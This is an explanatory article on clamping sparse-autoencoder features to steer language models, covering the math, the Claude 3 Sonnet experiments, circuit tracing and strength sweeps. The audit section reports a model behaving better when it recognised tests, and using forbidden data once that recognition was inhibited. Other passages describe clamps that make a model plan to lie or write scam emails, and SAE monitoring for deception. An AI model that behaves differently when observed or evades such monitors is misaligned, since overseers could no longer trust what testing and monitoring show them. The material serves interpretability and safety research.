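# Feature clamping: fixing a sparse-autoencoder feature's activation to steer a language model

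## What a feature is and how clamping changes it

Feature clamping is a way to intervene on a neural network while it runs. A researcher picks one of the patterns, called features, that a second, smaller network has found in the model's internal activity, holds it at a chosen strength, and looks at how the model's output changes. Researchers do this to find out what a feature does inside the model or to change what the model writes. Anthropic made the technique widely known in May 2024 with *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which applied it to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and with a public demo, Golden Gate Claude. People have since confused clamping with similar operations, but some short arithmetic clears up most of the confusion.

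### From neurons to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token at a time. Most current models are transformers, built as a stack of layers. For each token, the model carries a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, up through the stack, and each layer reads the vector and adds to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it as a direct path from the model's input to its output. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones only through this stream, so editing the vector halfway up the stack changes the input to every layer above.

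It is hard to know which of a model's activations to edit, because the numbers are unlabeled and single neurons mostly lack one clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, and this works because only a few concepts are present at once. On this view, the unit to look for is a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers across the whole activation vector that can be present weakly, strongly or not at all.

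A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that people train to find such directions. It rewrites the model's activation vector x, at one token, as a sum:

x = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + e(x)

Here b is a constant vector, the bias. Each dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation, a single number for how strongly the feature is present at this token. The last term, e(x), is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. The activations come from the other half of the SAE, the encoder:

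fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + aᵢ)

The encoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, using weights wᵢ, and adds a constant aᵢ. ReLU then keeps a positive result and replaces a negative one with zero, so a feature activation in this design is never negative. Training penalises both the squared error and the sum of the activations, and the second penalty drives most activations to exactly zero. Templeton and colleagues treat each direction as having length one and multiply the activation by the direction's original length. The formulas below do the same.

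The SAEs in "Scaling Monosemanticity" read the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token. A typical feature is therefore inactive at nearly every token, so clamping mostly turns on a feature that was off. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The remaining error can account for up to about a third of the variance, so how the edit handles that error matters a good deal.

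Researchers name a feature by reading the texts at which it is most active. In 2023, seven months before the work on Claude, Bricken and colleagues tested whether such a name also describes the feature's effect on the output, using a one-layer transformer. Their SAE read the layer's 512 neurons rather than the residual stream. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens at which the feature was active. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 as a prompt, clamped the feature (they wrote "pinned") at its highest observed value, and sampled continuations, which changed to match the feature's label.

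### The clamp, step by step

Templeton and colleagues set out their procedure in an appendix. To clamp feature i to a value c, the researcher does this at the layer that the SAE reads:

1. Run the model up to that layer and encode x, which gives all the feature activations.
2. Decode them into the reconstruction, subtract the reconstruction from x, and keep the difference, e(x).
3. Replace fᵢ(x) with c, leave every other activation as it was, and decode again.
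4. Add e(x) back, unchanged.
5. Put the resulting vector x′ in the place of x and run the remaining layers on it.

Researchers apply the edit to every input at every token position, in both the prompt and the text the model generates. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so the model returns to normal once they stop applying it.

The five steps reduce to one line. Write x̂ for the reconstruction, b + Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ. Replacing one activation takes out the term fᵢ(x) dᵢ and puts in c dᵢ, so the edited reconstruction is

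x̂′ = x̂ + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Since x̂ + e(x) is by definition the original x, adding the error back gives

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Clamping a feature moves the activation vector along the feature's decoder direction, by the difference between the value the researcher wants and the value the encoder computed. The bias, the other features and the reconstruction error cancel out, so a program that clamps one feature needs only that feature's encoder weights and decoder direction, and doesn't have to compute the millions of other features.

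This depends on step 4. If the researchers had passed on the edited reconstruction without the error, the later layers would have run on an imperfect copy of x, and any change in the output could have come from the copying errors instead of the clamp. With the error restored, clamping a feature to the value it already has changes nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose activation vectors have two numbers and the SAE has a single feature, with direction d = (1, 0), activation f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and bias b = (1, 0). Two tokens have the vectors (3, 4) and (1, 4). The feature is active on the first token, with f = 2, and inactive on the second, with f = 0.

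At the first token, the reconstruction is (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 4). Clamping the feature to 10 replaces the 2 with 10, so the reconstruction becomes (11, 0). Adding the error back gives (11, 4). The short form, (3, 4) + (10 − 2)(1, 0) = (11, 4), gives the same answer. At the second token, the feature's activation is 0, so the clamp adds 10 × (1, 0), and (1, 4) also becomes (11, 4). The clamp removes the difference between the two tokens' vectors because they differed only in this feature's activation.

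Additive steering instead adds a fixed multiple of a direction to the activation vector, regardless of how active the feature already is. Adding 10d moves the silent token's vector from (1, 4) to (11, 4), the same result as clamping. It moves the active token's vector from (3, 4) to (13, 4), which overshoots the clamped result by 2, the feature's original activation. In general, clamping to c and adding c times the feature's direction give the same result wherever the feature is silent, and differ by fᵢ(x) dᵢ wherever it is active.

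The other common variants fit the same formula.

| Operation | Amount of d added | (3, 4), active at 2 | (1, 4), silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 10 | 10 − f | (11, 4) | (11, 4) |
| Add 10d | 10 | (13, 4) | (11, 4) |
| Clamp to 0 (ablation) | −f | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Clamp to −5 | −5 − f | (−4, 4) | (−4, 4) |
| Add −5d | −5 | (−2, 4) | (−4, 4) |
| Conditional clamp to 10 | 10 − f, only where f > 0 | (11, 4) | (1, 4) |

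Ablation removes a feature's contribution, which is the same as clamping the feature to zero. It does nothing where the feature is inactive. Adding a fixed vector can't reproduce ablation, because the amount to remove differs from token to token. For example, subtracting 2d would ablate the feature at (3, 4) but would push (1, 4) down to (−1, 4). *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) formalizes this distinction by treating steering as a fixed edit and ablation as one that varies with the prompt. The paper also defines mean-ablation, which replaces the activation with a fixed reference value r instead of zero. This adds (r − f) times the feature's direction and keeps the SAE's error, so it is the same as clamping the feature to r.

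The encoder never outputs a negative activation, but Templeton and colleagues allow clamping to negative values because the decoder can multiply a feature's direction by −5 as easily as by 5. A negative clamp pushes the model's activations in the opposite direction. This doesn't obviously amount to "less than none" of the concept, and its effect has to be found by experiment.

Conditional clamping applies the clamp only to tokens where the feature is already active. Text unrelated to the feature therefore passes through unchanged, as the table's last row shows. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) used this method to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, choosing features by comparing their activations on dangerous and safe biology texts. The paper also notes that anyone who holds the weights can remove the clamp, because it is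 a hook attached to the running model. This limit applies to every variant here.

### What the clamp does not fix

Encoding x′ again after a clamp does not always return c. It does for the two tokens above, where (11, 4) encodes to 11 − 1 = 10. For a third token, (0, 4), the feature is inactive, and the clamp moves the vector to (10, 4), which encodes to 9. The encoder's weighted sum started at −1, below the threshold, so the first unit of the push only raised it to zero.

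A second reason, in a real SAE, is that the encoder detects a feature with the weights wᵢ and the decoder writes it with the direction dᵢ, and nothing forces the two to match. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the encoder as detecting features and the decoder as generating them, so they take the decoder's directions rather than the encoder's as the learned features. Moving x by some amount along dᵢ changes the encoder's sum by that amount times wᵢ · dᵢ, which may be more or less than one. It also shifts the readings of any other feature whose encoder weights overlap with dᵢ. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) counts changes in other features among the side effects of steering and calls their breadth and size "collateral spread". So a clamp fixes the coefficient that goes into the decoder, but the later layers receive only the vector x′, and the clamp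 doesn't determine how they respond to it.

### What "10×" means

Clamp values are usually given as multiples. Templeton and colleagues, for example, clamp their Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10× its maximum activation over the SAE's training data. If a feature's maximum is 8 and its activation at the current token is 2, clamping it to 10× sets it to 80, not 20. The distinction matters most at tokens where the feature is inactive, because multiplying an activation of zero by ten would leave it unchanged. Values this large are well outside the feature's range on ordinary text.

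The relative difference between clamping and adding shrinks as c grows. If c is k times the recorded maximum and the feature stays within its recorded range, the two displacements differ by at most 1/k of the amount added. At 10×, the difference is no more than a tenth, and it is zero at the great majority of tokens. At 1×, where the feature is already at its maximum, clamping changes nothing, while adding the same amount doubles the feature's contribution. The choice of operation therefore matters little for strong amplification but a lot for gentle edits and removal.

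Other work uses other units, so a value from one study can't be carried over directly to another. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamped a whole set of hazard-related features at once, each to 1 or 2 times its mean activation over the cases that the model had correctly flagged. Jørgensen and Hansen tried clamp values from 100 to 575 in raw activation units and picked the best one separately for each feature. With additive steering, it makes sense to compare the coefficient with the length of the activation vector, which differs widely between models. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured an average length of about 1,577 at the layer they steered in Qwen3-1.7B and about 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A coefficient of 10 is therefore under 1% of the vector's length in Qwen3-1.7B but more than a quarter of it in Llama-3.1-8B.

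### Neuronpedia's steering tool

Many people first encounter feature steering through Neuronpedia, an open-source platform where anyone can browse the features of open models and try steering with them. Judging by the methods listed in its *Steering* documentation, Neuronpedia does not clamp features, though the documentation likens the tool to Golden Gate Claude, which could lead readers to assume that it does.

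A user picks one or more features and sets the strength of each with a slider, and the default and steered models then answer the same message side by side. The user can choose from three steering methods. The default method, "Simple Additive", adds strength times vector to the activations, which is additive steering as defined above. A negative strength "removes" the feature, according to the documentation, but it actually subtracts a fixed amount whether or not the feature was active.

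"Orthogonal Decomp" multiplies the part of the activation vector along the chosen direction by the strength and leaves the rest unchanged. With direction d = (1, 0) and a strength of 0, both (3, 4) and (1, 4) become (0, 4). Ablation would leave both at (1, 4), because it subtracts only the feature's contribution as computed by the encoder.

"Projection Cap" keeps activations from exceeding the given strength along the vector. A cap of 2 along the first axis would reduce (3, 4) to (2, 4) and leave (1, 4) unchanged.

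None of the three sets an SAE activation to a fixed value. A general tool might avoid doing so because some steering vectors have no encoder, and without one there is no activation to replace. Neuronpedia also lets users upload their own vectors, made from a probe or from contrasting pairs of prompts, and these come with a model, a layer and a default strength but no encoder. This applies only to the main steering tool. Anthropic has released a separate library for circuit tracing, with a front end that Neuronpedia hosts, which lets researchers modify feature values and observe how the outputs change.

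### "Clamping" and "feature steering"

The term "feature steering" has been used loosely from the start. Templeton and colleagues introduce it broadly, as perturbing the network's activity along feature directions, and then say that they implemented it by clamping. Later authors have adopted either the broad sense or the clamping method. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen wrote out the clamp with its error term, credited the approach to Templeton and colleagues, and called the procedure "feature steering". In the same month, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen credited the same Anthropic paper with introducing feature steering, but their method adds a constant times the feature's unit direction at every token. They suppress a feature by adding a negative multiple of that direction, which differs from clamping the feature to zero.

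Papers use "steering" for both operations. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes it as clamping a feature to a constant value, higher to amplify the feature and lower to dampen it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that practitioners add scaled decoder directions, and *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* also defines steering this way. It seems best to use "feature steering" for the wider practice of changing a model's output by altering a feature's strength, and "clamping" only for replacing the activation.

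The word "clamp" can also mean a different operation. The small software library steerkit has a function of that name that doesn't need an SAE. It moves the activation vector until its projection onto a direction, or how far it extends along that direction, equals a target. In the two-dimensional example, a target of 11 gives every token a first coordinate of 11, including the token (0, 4). The SAE clamp to 10 moves that token to (10, 4), because it fixes only the feature's contribution and leaves the rest of the vector's component along that direction unchanged.

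## Clamping as a test of what a feature does

A feature's label comes from the texts that activate it. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the feature affects what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function. For each feature, they therefore tried to show both that the concept is present in the text when the feature is active and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behavior in a matching way.

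The test of the first claim used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 activations of a feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored well, but weak ones were less specific. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was slightly active for other San Francisco landmarks.

Clamping tests whether a feature affects the model's output in the way its label suggests. The researchers took a prompt on which the feature was inactive, held the feature at a high value, and compared the output with the model's ordinary reply. If the label described the feature's function, the output should turn to the label's subject, even though the prompt was quite unlike those used to choose the label. There would be no reason to expect this change if the feature had no function.

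However, the test shows only what a feature writes into the model, not what makes the feature active. For this reason, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which ranks kinds of evidence about SAE features by causal strength, rates a successful steering test as moderate evidence. The paper reports five pairs of opposite directions with a complete mismatch between what they read from the model and what they write into it.

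### The experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10× its maximum activation led Claude 3 Sonnet to describe itself as the bridge. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answers that it has none, but with the feature clamped it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research. Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure to 5× its maximum led the model to mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

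The code error feature makes a better test, because Templeton and colleagues first narrowed down its label and then clamped it to both positive and negative values. The feature was active on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so "typos in code" was too narrow a label. The researchers then gave the model a correct Python function for adding two numbers, along with a call to add 1 and 2. With the feature clamped to 3× its maximum, the model invented an error message. When the function contained the misspelling, a clamp at −5× made the model skip the error and print 3, as working code would have. When the prompt also ended with an extra Python input marker, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, though this result depended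 on the details of the prompt. A large, indiscriminate disturbance might damage the model's handling of code, but it would be unlikely to produce an error for correct code under a positive clamp and the right answer for faulty code under a negative one.

The addition feature was active on the names of functions that add, including functions that add only by calling another function. The researchers clamped it to 5× while the model evaluated a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

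Other clamps in the paper produced the following changes.

| Feature | Clamp value | Task | Output under the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Respond to a user who claims to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" | Calls the user "an unmatched genius"; the ordinary reply points out that the saying is old |
| Gender bias awareness | 5× | Complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question | Uses female pronouns and comments on the history of nursing; the ordinary reply mixes "he" and "she" |
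| Unsafe code | 5× | Write C code that copies a string | Reserves one byte too few and never frees the memory |
| Secrecy | 5× | Reason in a scratchpad before answering | Plans to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Scam emails | 10× | Write an email asking someone for money | Asks for $1,000,000; the ordinary reply refuses |
| AI assistant | −2× | Answer "Who are you?" | Claims to be a person |

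The researchers chose these examples, which show that some features have the expected effect but not how often clamping a randomly picked feature would have an effect that matches its label. They also chose the clamp value for each feature, usually trying values between −10× and 10×.

One experiment shows that the output from clamping a feature can fit more than one label. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to "forget" a word, which a transformer can't do, and the model claimed it had. They found that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they clamped that feature to 2× its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer. The second result fits its label more directly, because the first requires an explanation of why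 a representation of conflict should lead to candor.

### What a feature does without the clamp

Clamping an inactive feature on shows what its direction can cause, but not whether the model relies on the feature in ordinary use. For instance, clamping a feature for hatred and slurs at 20× made the model alternate between racist abuse and denouncing itself, and Templeton and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the model would say racist things when running normally.

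In its summary, Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion from the clamping results, that the features are likely "a faithful part" of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. Amplification alone doesn't support that conclusion. Ablating features on text where they are already active gives better evidence. Templeton and colleagues did this with a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which the model correctly answers with Sacramento. They ablated features one at a time and measured the effect on the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany. The largest effects came from features for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps toward the answer.

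Most of these features were not among the most active. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation across the prompt and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. Over this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and its ablation effect was 0.12. Attribution, which uses gradients to estimate a feature's effect on the output with less compute than ablation, correlated with ablation at about 0.81.

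The researchers then changed the question to ask who the biggest rival of Bryant's team was, which the model completes with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if each feature does what its label suggests. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the features they found were mostly about the input or the output and showed no interesting intermediate steps.

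### Features against vectors built from examples

Researchers could steer models before SAEs existed, which raises the question of what the features added. In one older method, they subtract the average activation vector for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it, then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it runs. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with clamping in seven cases. They built each vector from the one or two examples that had been enough to locate the corresponding feature, and tuned its strength by hand.

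In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the vectors steered about as well as the features. In the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the features worked. The comparison favored the features because the researchers selected cases in which feature steering had already succeeded, so a vector could at best match it. They also note that vectors built from more examples might match or beat the features. The result supports a narrower advantage for features, which is that one or two examples can be enough to find a usable direction once the SAE exists. Later benchmarks compare the two methods' steering more fairly.

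### Golden Gate Claude

In the same week as the paper, Anthropic let visitors to claude.ai click a Golden Gate logo and talk to a copy of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. Anthropic kept this copy online for 24 hours and warned that it might behave in unexpected, "even jarring" ways.

The model mentioned the bridge in most of its answers. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. It was also likely to say that it imagined itself looking like the bridge. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the demo's clamp value, so the demo may not have used the 10× value from the paper's experiment.

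Anthropic distinguished the demo from system prompts and fine-tuning, which can produce similar replies. A system prompt adds text to every input and could tell the model to pretend to be a bridge. Fine-tuning trains the model on more data, which changes its weights in ways that are hard to interpret. The demo instead changed the strength of one identified feature inside the model, which Anthropic called "a precise, surgical change". The operation was precise in that it acted on one known direction, but its effects were much less contained, and the bridge turned up in answers where it was irrelevant. A user couldn't have told from the conversation alone whether a clamp or a well-written system prompt was responsible, so the evidence that a feature caused the behavior came from knowing what Anthropic had changed.

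### Testing a chain of features

Clamping a single feature can link it to an output, but doesn't reveal the steps between them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. The transcoder imitates the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each of its 30 million features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones.

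For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which active features excite or suppress others on the way to the output. Because the graph describes the imitation, they treat it as a hypothesis about the real model and test it by intervening there. To inhibit a feature, they multiply its activation on that prompt by a negative number. To inject a feature, they activate one they found on another prompt. A multiplier of −1 therefore sets a feature to the opposite of its value on that prompt, whereas −1× in the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments set it to the opposite of its highest value on the training data.

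Because each feature writes to several layers, the intervention has to cover a range of them. Adding the feature's contribution afresh at each layer would risk counting it twice, since the MLP at layer 3 may already react to the change at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with what they call constrained patching. They start from the MLP outputs of an ordinary run and change only the feature's share of them:

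y′ₗ = yₗ + (M − 1) a dₗ

Here yₗ is the original MLP output at layer l, a is the feature's activation on the prompt, dₗ is the direction it writes at that layer, and M is the chosen multiplier. The researchers hold the MLP outputs at these values throughout the range of layers and let the model compute freely after it. They also keep the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, as they were in the ordinary run. Setting M to −1 subtracts twice the feature's contribution. Setting M to 0 ablates the feature, but the researchers often found this too weak to change the output. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanism a feature belongs to.

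Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word. With the attention patterns held fixed, inhibiting A is nearly certain to reduce B, because the graph's direct connections are computed from the same weights that carry the change. The experiment therefore tests the graph mainly by showing whether C and the word respond as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important check.

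Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. The imitation matched the real model's response to a disturbance reasonably well one layer later, but the errors compounded over further layers. In their case studies, the researchers usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, so the reported effect sizes are skewed upward.

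#### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model completed it with "Austin", which it might have done by working out that Dallas is in Texas or by using a memorized association between the two cities. The graph contained both a direct path and a two-step path through features for Texas.

Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the features that promote the word "Austin", while the features for naming a capital stayed about the same. The model then gave the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features about the same. The two interventions distinguish the features that represent the place from those that represent the kind of answer the question calls for.

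In the most telling test, the researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the same sentence and collected the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features should not have produced California's capital. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger injection.

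Other interventions matched predictions less closely. When Ameisen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, suppressing features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

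#### A planned rhyme

Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

They suppressed both features and injected one for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the likely last word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens. That is a useful control, because a crude push toward the word "green" might have worked at several positions. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so the planned word affected the wording of the line as well as its ending.

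To see how widely this held, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the published lines for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature can represent the animal without determining the exact word. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model didn't plan in the others or the transcoder missed the features. They also report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases come from these successes.

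### Interventions in audits of newer models

Anthropic has since used interventions of this kind to check models before release, and it reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's testing. In the 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model often recognized that it was being tested, so its good conduct might have depended on that recognition. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers checked this by inhibiting internal representations related to being tested and then repeating automated tests of the model's behavior.

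One of these was a feature labeled "fake or suspicious content", which had grown more active during training on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct. In one test, the model was under pressure to improve a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally refused to use the data, but when the feature was inhibited, it trained on the data while acknowledging that this broke the policy. In another test, the model ran a mine whose runoff was poisoning nearby villages. It normally identified the scenario as a test and declined to take part, but when the feature was inhibited, it continued production.

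Individual transcripts vary between runs, so the overall rates matter more. Inhibiting these representations generally increased misconduct, but the rate did not exceed that of the earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any of the experiments. Anthropic offers two explanations that the results can't distinguish. The representations may restrain misconduct directly, or the restraint may come from the model saying aloud that it is being tested, which it did less often under the intervention.

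In the audit, researchers also tested whether the features' natural activity, without any intervention, could predict which responses would be bad. They sampled 1,000 responses to 100 test prompts. Among responses that never mentioned a test, the predictions were weak but better than chance. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small but nonzero part of the variation. Inhibiting a feature can therefore visibly change a model's behavior even if the feature's natural variation explains little of that behavior.

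This audit is not a straightforward case of SAE clamping. The card refers to what the researchers inhibited as both "features" and "vectors", and describes the investigation as a mix of unsupervised and supervised methods. SAEs are unsupervised, while the supervised methods include vectors built from labeled examples, which can't be clamped in this sense. Transformer's news report on the card, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, uses the broader term "activation steering".

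The use of SAEs is clearer in the April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on the model's system card, describes an SAE trained about two-thirds of the way up the model and the use of gradient attribution to find features that affect the output. According to the related notes in *Section 4b*, an automated system sampled transcripts during training and monitored SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success in training). This monitoring reads feature activations without changing them. In the card's section on internal representations that mediate destructive actions, Anthropic also discusses a "dual role" for features of transgressive action.

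By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, with only modest effects on its behavior so far. Anthropic's summary refers to representations in general and doesn't attribute the finding to SAE features or clamping.

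## How the result depends on the clamp's strength

Nearly all the clamps on Claude 3 Sonnet pushed a feature past any activation it had reached on the SAE's training data. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results typically require this. The value needed varied from feature to feature, so they usually tried values from −10 to 10 times the feature's maximum activation on that data. At around ±100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as a single token repeated endlessly.

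Researchers suspect that the large clamp values compensate for moving only one feature at a time. On ordinary text, a concept tends to activate several related features together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature and four related ones all reach an activation of 8 on texts about their shared subject, and that the direction of each related feature has a cosine of 0.5 with the first feature's direction. Each related feature then adds 8 × 0.5 = 4 units along the first feature's direction, so the five together move the activation vector 8 + 4 × 4 = 24 units that way. To move it as far with the first feature alone, a researcher has to clamp that feature to 24, three times its maximum of 8.

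The way the SAE is trained may contribute slightly to the effect. Templeton and colleagues note that the training penalty on activations makes an SAE systematically underestimate them. The recorded maximum would therefore be too low, though probably not by a factor of five or ten.

### A state the model never enters by itself

If a clamp works only at several times the feature's highest recorded activation, the later layers receive a vector that ordinary text doesn't produce. Their response may therefore reflect how the model handles unusual input rather than what the feature normally does. The explanation from related features doesn't remove this problem, because the clamp to 24 in the example above matches the natural shift along one direction but leaves out what the four related features would have added in other directions.

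The objection applies to strong amplification and to negative clamps. It is much weaker against ablation, because zero is a feature's usual value. It also can't easily explain why the output under a strong clamp is so often about the right subject. But a direction could have a different effect at 10× than at the strengths it normally reaches. To test this, researchers have to vary the strength and compare the feature's effects with those of other disturbances of the same size.

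### One feature at several strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did both on instruction-tuned versions of three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They describe the usual check on a label, steering one feature at one strength, as one cell of a "steering grid". The columns are strengths, and the rows are a single feature, several features at once, and a random direction that changes the activation vector by the same amount.

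One study adds feature directions instead of clamping features. The difference is probably small at the strengths it used on Qwen, 500 and 1,000, because no feature's average activation rose by more than about 32 from the practical texts to the introspective ones.

One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", after texts in which the model denies having thoughts or emotions. The researchers asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as whether it is sentient, and sampled 12 replies to each at five clamp strengths. In the table, word variety is the share of distinct words in a reply, relative to the unsteered replies. A reply counts as intact if it repeats no five-word phrase and at least 60% of its words are distinct.

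| Strength | Replies with a disclaimer | Flagged by loop and length checks | Word variety | Intact replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 90% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 93% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 13% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

At +500, a contemplative voice largely replaced the disclaimers, with lines such as "I ponder on the nature of thought", and words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. This suggests that the direction does more than produce disclaimers, since adding more of it should otherwise not have made them rarer. However, most replies at +500 went on to repeat their own phrases, and at +1,000 no reply was intact, so the 0% disclaimer rate at that strength mainly reflects broken text.

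The result is cleaner in Gemma. Clamping a similarly labeled feature at −200 cut the share of replies with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. Word variety stayed at 98% of its baseline, and 89% of the replies were intact.

A less dramatic reading of the Qwen result is that the label was poor from the start. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the feature's top texts to two new AI labelers, both described introspective reflection and neither mentioned disclaimers. A contemplative voice roughly fits that description. The original label was also based on the study's own pool of replies, not the broad text collections researchers normally use. On either reading, a single test at −500 would have shown a modest drop in disclaimers and seemed to confirm a label that the test at +500 contradicts.

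Not every feature behaved this way. For a feature labeled as humans creating art, the share of replies with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1,000 to 98.6% at +500, then fell to 91.7%. For one labeled as metaphysical questions, the share fell to 1.4% at +1,000, but 88.9% of the replies at that strength were loops or word salad. A curve that rises and then falls is therefore evidence of a second behavior only if the text at the strongest clamp is still coherent.

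### Several features at once, and random directions

The researchers then combined the disclaimer feature with two others, labeled philosophy of mind and wonder. With any one of the three clamped to −500, the model could still do practical tasks such as writing a tomato soup recipe or instructions for changing a tire. With all three clamped to −500, it kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)", even though none of the three labels suggests a link to recipes.

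Three directions together push the vector almost twice as far as one, so the size of the disturbance might have caused the invented codes. To check, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied 50 random directions at −1,000. Like the joint push, these lengthened the vector by roughly half and turned it by about 50 degrees. The invented codes appeared in 7 of 72 replies under the joint push and 6 of 2,400 under the random directions. Under the joint push, the codes were concentrated in replies to the recipe and tire prompts, but the contrast was just as large on the recipe prompt alone, with 4 of 12 replies against 2 of 400.

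These counts cover only one kind of damage. The random directions cut word variety by about a third, and the loop and length checks flagged 8.5% of their replies, compared with 4.2% for the joint push. Five other trios of features, matched for size, produced no invented codes in 360 replies, but the same checks flagged between 8% and 54% of replies, depending on the trio. On Qwen, the direction had a clearer effect on the kind of damage than on whether any occurred.

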